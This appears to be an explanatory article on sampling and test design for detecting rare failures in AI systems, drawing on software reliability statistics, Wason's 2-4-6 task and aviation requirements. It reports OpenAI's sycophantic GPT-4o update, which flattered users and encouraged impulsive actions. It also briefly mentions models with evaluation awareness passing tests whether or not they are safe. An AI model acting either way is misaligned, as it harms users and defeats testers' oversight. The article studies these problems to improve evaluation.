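# Sampling and test design for detecting rare failures in AI systems

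## What a run of passed tests can and cannot show

Before releasing an AI system, a developer usually tests it by running it on a set of inputs and having a person or a program judge whether each output is acceptable. Developers publish the results as evidence of safety, and regulators have begun to rely on them. But a system can pass every test and still fail in use, either because the tests left out the conditions in which it fails or because it fails so rarely that the tests happened to miss it. Sampling and test design for rare failures covers which inputs to choose, how many to run, and what can be concluded from the results. Much of the theory is older than modern AI and comes from software engineering, medicine and industrial quality control.

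### Failures, rates and the mix of inputs

A failure is an output that breaks the system's requirements. Software engineers call the person or thing that recognises failures the oracle (Strigini and Littlewood, *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, 1997). The requirements for language models are often loose, so the number of failures depends on how they are interpreted. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares models on 9,000 answers each to the same 90 prompts. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but it failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers. How the two models compare depends on which of these outcomes count as failures.

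The operating distribution is the mix of inputs and conditions that occur in real use, and how often each occurs. The failure rate is the probability that the system fails on one use drawn at random from that distribution. The rate therefore depends on the setting as well as the system, and two groups of users can experience very different rates from the same program. In representative sampling, testers draw their tests at random from the operating distribution, so the share of tests that the system fails estimates the failure rate. In selective sampling, they draw from only part of the distribution, or with different frequencies, whether they intend to or not.

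Suppose a system is used a million times a day, and 0.1% of those uses involve unusual inputs. The system fails on 10% of the unusual inputs and never on ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.001 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which amounts to 100 failures a day.

Now suppose that testers run 10,000 representative tests. Each passes with probability 0.9999, so the probability that all of them pass is 0.9999 raised to the power 10,000, or about 0.37. The testers will almost certainly have tried some unusual inputs, about ten on average, but the system fails on only one in ten of these, so it often passes all ten. Testers who use only ordinary inputs will never find the failure, however many tests they run.

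### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because the inputs that cause it are rare, or because a common input seldom triggers it. If one popular question made up a tenth of all use and got a harmful answer once in a thousand times, the failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, even though every tester would include that question in their tests.

Conventional software mostly shows the first kind. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a program that fails once on an input will fail on it every time until someone repairs the fault, provided that "input" covers everything that affects the program, such as the state of its memory. Their example is control software that reads a temperature and behaves differently when the temperature is in a narrow critical range, which happens 1% of the time. A random sample may contain few or no temperatures from that range.

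Language models add the second kind because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a different answer on each run. The probability that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour is its elicitation probability. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures from fixed prompts at every setting tried, and concludes that a few samples per prompt understate the risk. Testers come away reassured because a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1%, sampled five times, yields no failure 95% of the time.

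Published results can confuse the share of prompts that produce a failure with the share of answers that are failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) discusses the document that Anthropic released with Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that on four prompts, or 1.2%, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The share of harmful answers among all 1,640 also matters, because users receive individual answers, but it cannot be recovered from the report.

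The distinction determines how testers should allocate their runs. With 10,000 runs on 10,000 separately drawn prompts, the chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 failure is 37% for either kind. If the testers instead draw 1,000 prompts and run each ten times, the chance of a miss stays at 37% for the popular question but rises to 52% for the unusual inputs, each of which fails on one run in ten. If one unusual input in ten failed on every run and the other nine never failed, the chance of a miss would be 90%, because repeating a prompt would add no information.

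### The zero-failure bound

When every test passes, the observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. Statisticians therefore ask how high the true rate could be before a clean run became implausible. Let p be the failure rate and n the number of independent, representative tests. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

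(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The equation then reduces to np ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

Solving for n gives the number of consecutive passes needed to meet a target: 299 for a failure rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Each tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many tests. In the example, 10,000 clean tests give a bound of 0.03%, which allows up to 300 failures a day, three times the true number.

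Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for medicine in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the rate of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. Surgeons had called one such procedure the method of choice on such evidence.

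The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would lie at or above the true failure rate in at least 95% of the repetitions. To say that this particular system's rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, testers also need a prior, which is a belief about the rate before testing. If the prior treats all rates as equally likely, the two approaches give nearly the same result. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out both for the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To reach 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the classical calculation, which uses no prior, requires 4,603 demands without a failure. The Bayesian calculation, which uses the equal-likelihood prior, requires 4,602. A different prior could change the number much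 more.

### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation multiplied the probabilities of single passes, which is valid only if the tests are independent. Test prompts for language models often come in families that share a template, so a model that passes one prompt in a family will probably pass the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within families. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand prompts are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.03% to roughly 0.1%. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation within families does raise the bound.

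Representative draws are harder to get. A clean result bounds the failure rate on the distribution that the tests came from, but Kaur shows that it places no bound on the failure rate in use unless the tester can link the two distributions. In the example, the testers have such a link if they know that the inputs they left out make up 0.1% of use. At worst the system fails on all of those inputs, which means 1,000 failures a day, and further tests on ordinary inputs cannot improve that worst case.

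Current safety tests differ measurably from everyday use. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts in the collections scored 0.18 for textual similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. The comparison covers only everyday traffic, so the collections may well resemble what attackers send, but no large public record of real attacks exists to check that.

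The system also has to stay the same. Strigini and Littlewood describe the strict practice in some nuclear work, where any changed program is treated as a new one and evaluated from the start. Even this can be too lenient, because if a developer fixes each fault and repeats the same test, a poor system will eventually pass by luck. Littlewood and Wright therefore count the earlier failure against the repaired program. Under their rule, a reactor program that fails on its 1,000th demand must, after the repair, complete 5,635 more without failure, instead of the original 4,602. The rule still assumes that the repair introduced no new fault. Developers revise language models often, and passes from last month's version are evidence about this month's only under a similar assumption. Changes in how people use the system also matter, because they alter the operating distribution even if the software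 doesn't change.

Finally, the bound depends on the judge recognising failures. *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009), from the American standards organisation ASTM, corrects for missed failures by dividing the bound by the share of failures that the judge catches. If an automated grader misses a fifth of them, the bound after 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03% to 0.0375%. This increase is small, but the correction applies only if testers know the miss rate and it is constant. If a grader always misses one type of failure, the tests set no bound on how often that type occurs.

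### A pass as evidence

Bayesian reasoning reaches the same conclusions by another route, and it covers tests that are not representative. Write the belief that a system is unsafe as odds, the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe. After a test result, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

probability of the result if the system is unsafe ÷ probability of the result if it is safe.

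Passing a test lowers the odds that a system is unsafe only to the extent that an unsafe system is more likely than a safe one to fail it. If safe and unsafe systems pass equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of passes changes the odds.

Suppose someone gives even odds that the system in the example has its fault, and suppose the system would never fail without it. The table shows how different clean runs would change that belief.

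| Tests, all passed | Chance of this result with the fault present | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 representative inputs | 37% | 27% |
| 1,000 representative inputs, ten runs each | 52% | 34% |
| 30,000 representative inputs | 5% | 5% |
| Any number of ordinary inputs | 100% | 50% |
| 29 unusual inputs | 5% | 4% |

Twenty-nine tests on the group of inputs where a failure is concentrated are as likely to detect it as about 30,000 tests drawn at random from all inputs. To target that group, testers must already suspect that it is different.

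Kaur uses a more demanding comparison, between a system with a given failure rate and one with half that rate. If the higher rate is 1%, it takes 458 consecutive passes to cut the odds that the system has that rate by a factor of ten. If the higher rate is 1 in 10,000, it takes 46,049. Seven of the eight published test suites in Kaur's audit have at least the 299 prompts that the zero-failure bound requires at 1%, but the largest has only 2,100, short of the 2,995 required at 0.1%. Passing such a suite is real evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones. Even if the largest suite's prompts were independent and representative, a system with a 1-in-10,000 failure rate would pass all of them 81% of the time.

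The ratio also applies to adversarial search, in which people or algorithms choose inputs to make the system fail. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure against a new model cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure cuts those odds by only a third, even though its success rate against unsafe models is the same. A hundred attempts by one expert, each building on the last, count as one trial. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it can recognise when it is being tested, may pass whether or not it is safe, which moves the ratio towards 1.

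### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Testing to find faults and testing to measure reliability call for different samples. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which measures how reliable software is on inputs drawn as they would occur in real use. A tester looking for faults should choose inputs that seem likely to cause failures, but that choice biases a reliability estimate unless the tester corrects for it.

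Suppose testers in the example try 30 unusual inputs and see three failures. They have proved that the fault exists, which 10,000 representative tests might not have done. But the 10% they observed is the failure rate on unusual inputs. To get the rate in use, they must know the share of such inputs, here 0.1%, and multiply by it. Importance sampling, a statistical method, extends this reweighting to tests drawn from a deliberately altered distribution. When there is no such correction, Strigini and Littlewood advise leaving hand-picked tests out of the reliability calculation or, to be cautious, counting only the ones that fail.

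Finding and fixing many faults can also give a misleading impression of how much safer the system has become. Strigini and Littlewood cite an analysis of field data by Adams, who found that about 30% of the faults in the systems he studied would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could remove dozens of these faults and barely change the failure rate. Operational testing tends to reveal faults in proportion to how often they cause failures, and a modest number of tests can be effective. The synchronisation fault that delayed the first Space Shuttle launch had a probability of more than 1 in 100 per mission, so by the zero-failure bound, 299 realistic simulated missions would have had a better than 95% chance of exposing it.

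Neither kind of testing always leaves a program more reliable after programmers fix the faults it finds. Frankl and colleagues constructed cases in which each kind does better than the other. How well debug testing works depends on whether the testers are right about where the faults are. Frankl and colleagues also measure a fault's importance only by how often it appears, but a fault that appears once in ten million uses may deserve its own search if it would cause a catastrophe.

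## How testers gather favourable evidence: the 2-4-6 experiment and a ChatGPT update

Testers who search for faults start with a belief about where the faults are, and they may test that belief badly. Psychologists have studied how people test their beliefs since 1960, when the British psychologist Peter Wason published a small experiment with sets of three numbers.

### Wason's task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each set, and Wason said whether the set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. If they were wrong, he told them so, and they carried on for up to 45 minutes. The rule was that the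 numbers must be in increasing order.

Most students guessed a narrower rule, most often that the numbers increase by two. One first-year student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. Wason told her that each set fitted, and she announced that the rule was to keep adding two. Every set that increases by two is also in increasing order, so she could have continued for ever without being told that a set didn't fit. The set 2, 4, 7 would have refuted her guess, because it breaks her rule but fits Wason's. A set that Wason rejected, such as 6, 4, 2, would not have helped her much, because her rule excludes it too.

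Six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Students could try again, and *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 21 of the 29 eventually found the rule. The six who were right the first time had tried an average of 8.0 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22 who were wrong. On average, the six tried 1.79 sets that conflicted with their own stated reasons for every set that agreed with them. For the 22, the ratio was 0.24, and 15 of them tried no conflicting sets.

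Wason considered whether students who were used to number puzzles had assumed that only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6. That could explain the 13 who made a single mistake, ten of whom got the rule right at their next announcement. It doesn't explain the nine who made two or more mistakes, since their first mistake had shown them that a rule could fit all their examples and still be wrong. Three students announced the rejected rule again in different words. In *Peter Wason (1924–2003)* (2003), Evans and Johnson-Laird describe a later study in which Wason asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most replied that they would keep trying sets that fitted it. Evans and Johnson-Laird also record an early objection, from Wetherick in 1962, that the task tricked its subjects.

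### When positive tests cannot refute a guess

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, worked out how much of the difficulty came from the task itself. They call a test positive if it examines a case the tester expects to have the property of interest, and negative if the tester expects the case to lack it. If the tester guesses that the rule is "increasing by two", 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative one.

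Klayman and Ha drew diagrams of two sets. The hypothesised set contains every case that fits the tester's guess, and the true set contains every case that has the property. How the two sets overlap determines whether a test can refute the guess. In the table, the guess is always "increasing by two", while the true rule changes.

| True rule | Position of the two sets | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
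|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Hypothesised set lies inside the true set | None exists | 2, 4, 7 gets a yes |
| Three even numbers | Sets partly overlap | 1, 3, 5 gets a no | 4, 6, 2 gets a yes |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Hypothesised set surrounds the true set | 1, 3, 5 gets a no | None exists |
| Increasing by two | Sets coincide | None exists | None exists |

The opening example, 2, 4, 6, fits both the guess and the true rule. If no triple fit both, every positive test would refute the guess.

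Wason's design put his students in the first row, where positive tests are useless. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who ran only negative tests would have learned just as little. Testers outside the laboratory seldom know which row applies to them. Klayman and Ha object to the advice to "seek disconfirmation" because it is ambiguous. It can mean testing cases that the tester expects to lack the property, or testing the cases most likely to prove the guess wrong. Both lead to the same tests in Wason's task, but they can conflict in other tasks.

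### Why positive testing often works

They conflict most when the property is rare. Suppose the hypothesised set is the same size as the true set, so the guess wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. A positive test samples from the small hypothesised set, which contains all the wrong inclusions, while a negative test samples from the much larger set of other cases, which contains the omissions. If p is the share of cases that have the property, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely to refute the guess as a negative one.

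Suppose a system accepts 10,000 types of input and fails on 100 of them. A tester suspects 100 types, of which 40 do fail. Testing one of the suspected types proves the tester wrong 60% of the time. The other 9,900 types include the 60 failures the tester missed, so testing one of those proves the tester wrong about 0.6% of the time. The first rate is 99 times the second, as the formula gives for p = 0.01. A tester who only wants to know whether the theory is right is therefore much better off testing the suspected types.

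The two kinds of error do different amounts of harm, though. The 60 wrong suspects are false alarms, but the 60 failures among the unsuspected types will reach users. Testing the suspects will never reveal these failures, and a tester who draws unsuspected types at random needs nearly 500 tests for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Klayman and Ha recommend examining people who tested negative for a serious infectious disease when a missed case does more harm than an unnecessary treatment.

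They also describe an easier way to find omissions, which is to start from cases already known to have the property and check whether the guess covers them. Meteorologists can visit the sites of real tornadoes to see whether the weather conditions they thought necessary were present. In the example, if failure reports came evenly from all 100 failing types, 60% of the reports would concern types the tester had not suspected. The method needs failures that somebody has already noticed, so before a release it depends on records from earlier versions or similar systems.

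Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing applies to a tester who is looking for failures. A tester who wants to show that the system works is looking for successes, which are much more common. This tester's positive tests are the 9,900 types expected to work, each with a 0.6% chance of proving the tester wrong. The preference for positive tests that leads the first tester to the likely failures therefore leads this one to a long run of passes, even if both have the same beliefs about the same system.

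### Looking outside the first guess

A change of labels can get people to test more widely. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and colleagues kept Wason's rule but, instead of answering yes or no, called a set DAX if its numbers were in increasing order and MED if they were not. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, yet they solved the problem much more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both. When they tested a set they expected to be MED, they were also testing one they expected not to be DAX, so they looked outside their first guess without being told to prove themselves wrong. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi reported in 2023 that training people to think in opposites also helped them refute wrong guesses in Wason's task.

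### Software testers

A software tester usually works from a specification, a document that describes what the program should do. If it says a form accepts ages from 18 to 99, the tester will probably try 30 and 65 and may never try a blank field or a negative number. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments in which people of varying expertise tended to test only the functions the specification described. Expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced this tendency. *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman, 1994) reports the same tendency in every condition tested. When testers were asked to think aloud as they worked, their hypotheses came largely from the specification.

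*Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 2005) reports that testers used about four positive tests, designed to show that the program works, for every test that challenged it. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification invented one and then favoured positive tests of it.

The preference also seems to make testers miss defects. *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD* (2013) describes earlier academic experiments on test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before code. Negative tests were rare in those experiments, but each was substantially more likely than a positive test to detect a defect.

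Deadlines may strengthen testers' bias towards favourable evidence. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment in Oulu, Finland, with three replications. Testers designed more tests that followed the specification than went beyond it, and in the pooled results time pressure increased the imbalance. Salman and colleagues suggest having people concentrate on tests that go beyond the specification and leaving the rest to automated testing.

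These studies measure which tests people choose, but provide less evidence about why. A tester who stays within the specification may want the program to pass, or may think that checking the specification is the job. Either way, unspecified behaviour goes untested, but the second kind of tester might test it if asked.

### Language models on the same task

Language models now write and run tests themselves, and two studies from 2026 gave them versions of Wason's task. Jhaveri and colleagues ran 11 model set-ups through 80 number games each, with up to 45 tests per game. The model had to state its current guess before each test, so the researchers could check whether the test fit the guess. Every set-up ran more tests that fit its guess than tests that didn't. Success ranged from 6% of games for the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answering without written reasoning, to 73% for Google's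 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Set-ups that ran more conflicting tests generally found more rules, but other abilities mattered too. When the researchers switched on written reasoning in Qwen3-32B, its success rate rose from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio of conflicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

Jhaveri and colleagues then tried on the models the two remedies designed for people. One prompt used the DAX and MED labels. The other told the model to pick a property of its last set and build a new set with the opposite property. Among the six set-ups with written reasoning, average success rose from 42% to 56% across the two prompts. Among the five without it, the average rose from 19% to 25% with the opposites prompt but fell to 13% with the DAX and MED prompt. Training can partly replace the prompt. Qwen3-8B's success rate nearly tripled after the researchers trained it on tests that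 a larger model had chosen under the opposites prompt.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers with words, partly because models' training data probably includes the 2-4-6 task. In one game the model sees "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and must discover that the rule is "animals". All three are vertebrates, so the natural first guess is too narrow. The researchers built all 100 games this way, to match the first row of the table.

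The best of the 12 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of its games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. The models without special training in reasoning won at most 41%, and between 66% and 82% of their tests were positive. Across all 12, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. Another weakness of the stronger models was guessing about the words themselves, such as their first letter, instead of their meaning. GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one such guess in 92% of the games it lost.

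The two studies show that a model can keep gathering evidence that agrees with a wrong guess, and that changing the prompt can make some models do this less. Neither study asked models to test software. Bertolazzi and colleagues also chose games in which negative tests are the best way to correct a narrow guess, so the correlation does not show that positive testing would hurt a model looking for rare failures.

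### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, after favourable tests, OpenAI released a faulty update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It later published two accounts of what had happened. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

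OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller history. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

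Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed collections of prompts, generally looked good, especially those of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who had the new version seemed to like it.

The warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before OpenAI launches it. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

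No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but had not made this research part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users seeking direct harm, but sycophancy can also harm users who have no malicious intent.

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the problem was what the test measured. The new behaviour was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days of the full release, so users in the trial had very likely encountered it. OpenAI judged its A/B tests by side-by-side preferences, patterns of use, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used to train the model. A sycophantic model could be expected to do at least as well on such a test as a balanced one, so the good result was hardly any evidence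 against sycophancy.

All of this is evidence that a test was missing, but it does not show that anyone at OpenAI picked the tests because the update would pass them. Wason could see how his students chose their numbers because they wrote down a reason for each set, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable about how it chose its evaluations.

The decision to launch is better evidence of bias, since OpenAI had unfavourable evidence and gave it less weight than the favourable evidence. But one bad outcome doesn't prove bias. The staff's misgivings were vague, and it may have been reasonable to discount them if staff had felt the same about many updates that turned out well. OpenAI gives no figures on how often that happened. A clearer sign of bias would be a record of OpenAI delaying launches when the numbers were bad and the staff were happy, but going ahead when the numbers were good and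 the staff were unhappy. Unlike Wason's students, companies have a reason to favour launching, and so do developers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI's changes dealt with both problems. It began adding sycophancy evaluations to the release process and promised better offline evaluations and A/B tests. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using user feedback. For launch decisions, it committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.

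New evaluations for sycophancy will not catch the next harmful behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. To help find such behaviours, OpenAI planned to let volunteers try some updates before launch and give feedback. Volunteers can report problems that have no test yet, but only if they recognise them as problems, and many of the people who tried the April update liked it.

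## Aircraft software: why testing could not show one failure in a billion hours

Even testers with no bias towards good news may be unable to run enough tests. Civil aviation met this problem early because it aims for each kind of catastrophic failure to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ an hour. In 1993, two pairs of researchers published arguments that no practical amount of testing could confirm that software met such a target.

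### Where the target comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, and for the rules that followed it. In the 1960s, the regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Analysing every hazard to check the total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and allowed each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹).

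Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 0.1 chance of at least one such failure. (This implies about 100 million flight hours, or nine hours a day for each aircraft.) They thought the requirement reasonable because the system is one of many on board. If there were 100 possible failures of this kind and each only just met the limit, the fleet could expect about ten catastrophes.

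However, the target did not cover software faults. DO-178B, the industry's software standard, set no numerical failure rate because its drafters did not trust any available method of estimating one. Instead, developers followed prescribed practices for writing and checking software. The FAA still accepts this approach for systems too complex to test exhaustively, and asks for more rigour where a failure would be more severe. Littlewood and Strigini objected that if 10⁻⁹ comes from an analysis of the risk to the aircraft, it must apply to failures from every cause.

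### How long a test would take

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), treat a flight program as a long series of runs. The program receives K inputs an hour and has the same small probability p of failing on each. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to 1 − e^(−Ktp).

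Their example allows a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ an hour. A program that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so p can be no more than about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that exactly meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for a failure in proportion:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
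|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Systems of this kind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies. Testing would be impractical even if the requirement were relaxed to 10⁻⁹ failures an hour. By the zero-failure bound, 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years on 10,000 copies. Tests can quickly expose a program that fails once in 1,000 hours. But a program that fails once in ten million hours, 100 times too often, will probably pass any test that a manufacturer can afford.

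### Software that can run faster or in parallel

Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs seldom and can be tested fast. What matters is the number of inputs in a flight, so

expected test time = time per test × inputs per flight ÷ allowed probability of failure.

If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs the same 1.14 million years of testing. A system that receives one input an hour needs 32 years, one a day needs 1.3 years, and one a month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli did not expect these shorter times to help much with aircraft. Engineers cannot slow down a flight control system to make it easier to test, slower systems usually do more computing per input, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

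Software that handles separate requests, such as a chatbot, comes closer to the exception, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once without needing an aircraft for each. Suppose the target is one failure in a billion requests, each request takes ten seconds, and 10,000 copies run at once. The test would need three billion requests and take about five weeks. For a target of one in a million, it would take less than an hour.

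When tests run that fast, judging the results becomes the weak point. Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that nobody can inspect millions of results by hand, and that an automated check can usually cover only some of the conditions a correct answer must meet.

Running copies in parallel also misses failures that build up over time. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that the software will run for two hours. One of their example programs has a counter that overflows, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run correctly for 35,040 hours, then failed on the leap day in 2020. Both programs violate Butler and Finelli's assumption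 that p stays the same.

Testers can catch the counter problem by treating a whole session of realistic length as one test, but each test then takes longer. They can catch the leap-day problem only if they think to vary the date. The exception therefore fits software best when each request starts afresh and a program can reliably judge the answer. It fits less well for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations or works on one task for days.

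### Why fixing faults does not shorten the wait

Developers normally repair a program when it fails, and its failure rate falls. Reliability growth models are formulas fitted to the record of these failures and repairs. Developers use them to estimate the program's current failure rate and predict how it will improve. In principle, this could shorten testing, because a developer could observe the early improvement and project the rest.

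Butler and Finelli tried this on program A1, one of six from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. A1 failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. A straight line fits the logarithms of the failure rates fairly well and implies that each repair divides the failure rate by about four. On that trend, A1 would meet the requirement of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs.

But a developer can only repair a bug after it has appeared. The 23rd bug would cause a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so at ten inputs a second it would take about 340,000 years to appear. The same calculation for the other five programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For A1, the model reduces the testing time only to about a third of the 1.14 million years needed to see one failure at the target rate, because the last bug to be fixed is nearly as rare as the failures the target allows. Even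 this saving assumes that the trend continues while the failure rate falls by another factor of more than 200 billion.

Littlewood and Strigini found that testing buys less as it goes on. They applied a growth model to failure records from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ mean time to failure |
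|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing one improves the program less.

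Some of those remaining faults can be extremely rare, like the 5,000-year faults in Adams's 1984 field data. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third in 1993 and at 30% in their 1997 guidelines, but the argument holds with either figure. A fault that appears once in 5,000 years has a failure rate of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If its effect on an aircraft were catastrophic, that rate would be about 23 times the 10⁻⁹ target.

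Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite Adams for evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because the next repair is as likely to make the program worse as better. Most growth models assume that repairs work, or average the bad ones in with the good. In a safety-critical program, the harm from one bad repair could outweigh the benefit of all the earlier repairs.

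### What a clean period implies about the next one

Suppose testing has ended with the program running for some time without failure. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to ask how long it would continue. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate and began with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is

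t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Its chance of running for a billion more is about one in a million. To have an even chance of that, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

They admitted that this prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program before testing it. A more general version describes prior belief with two positive numbers, a and b, and replaces the formula with

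((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

They then asked what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that the program had a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One prior that gives this result has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. Anyone who holds this prior gives the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the test raises this only to 50%. With another such prior, a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before the test is 49.9%. Almost all the confidence comes from the prior, so the prior needs its own evidence.

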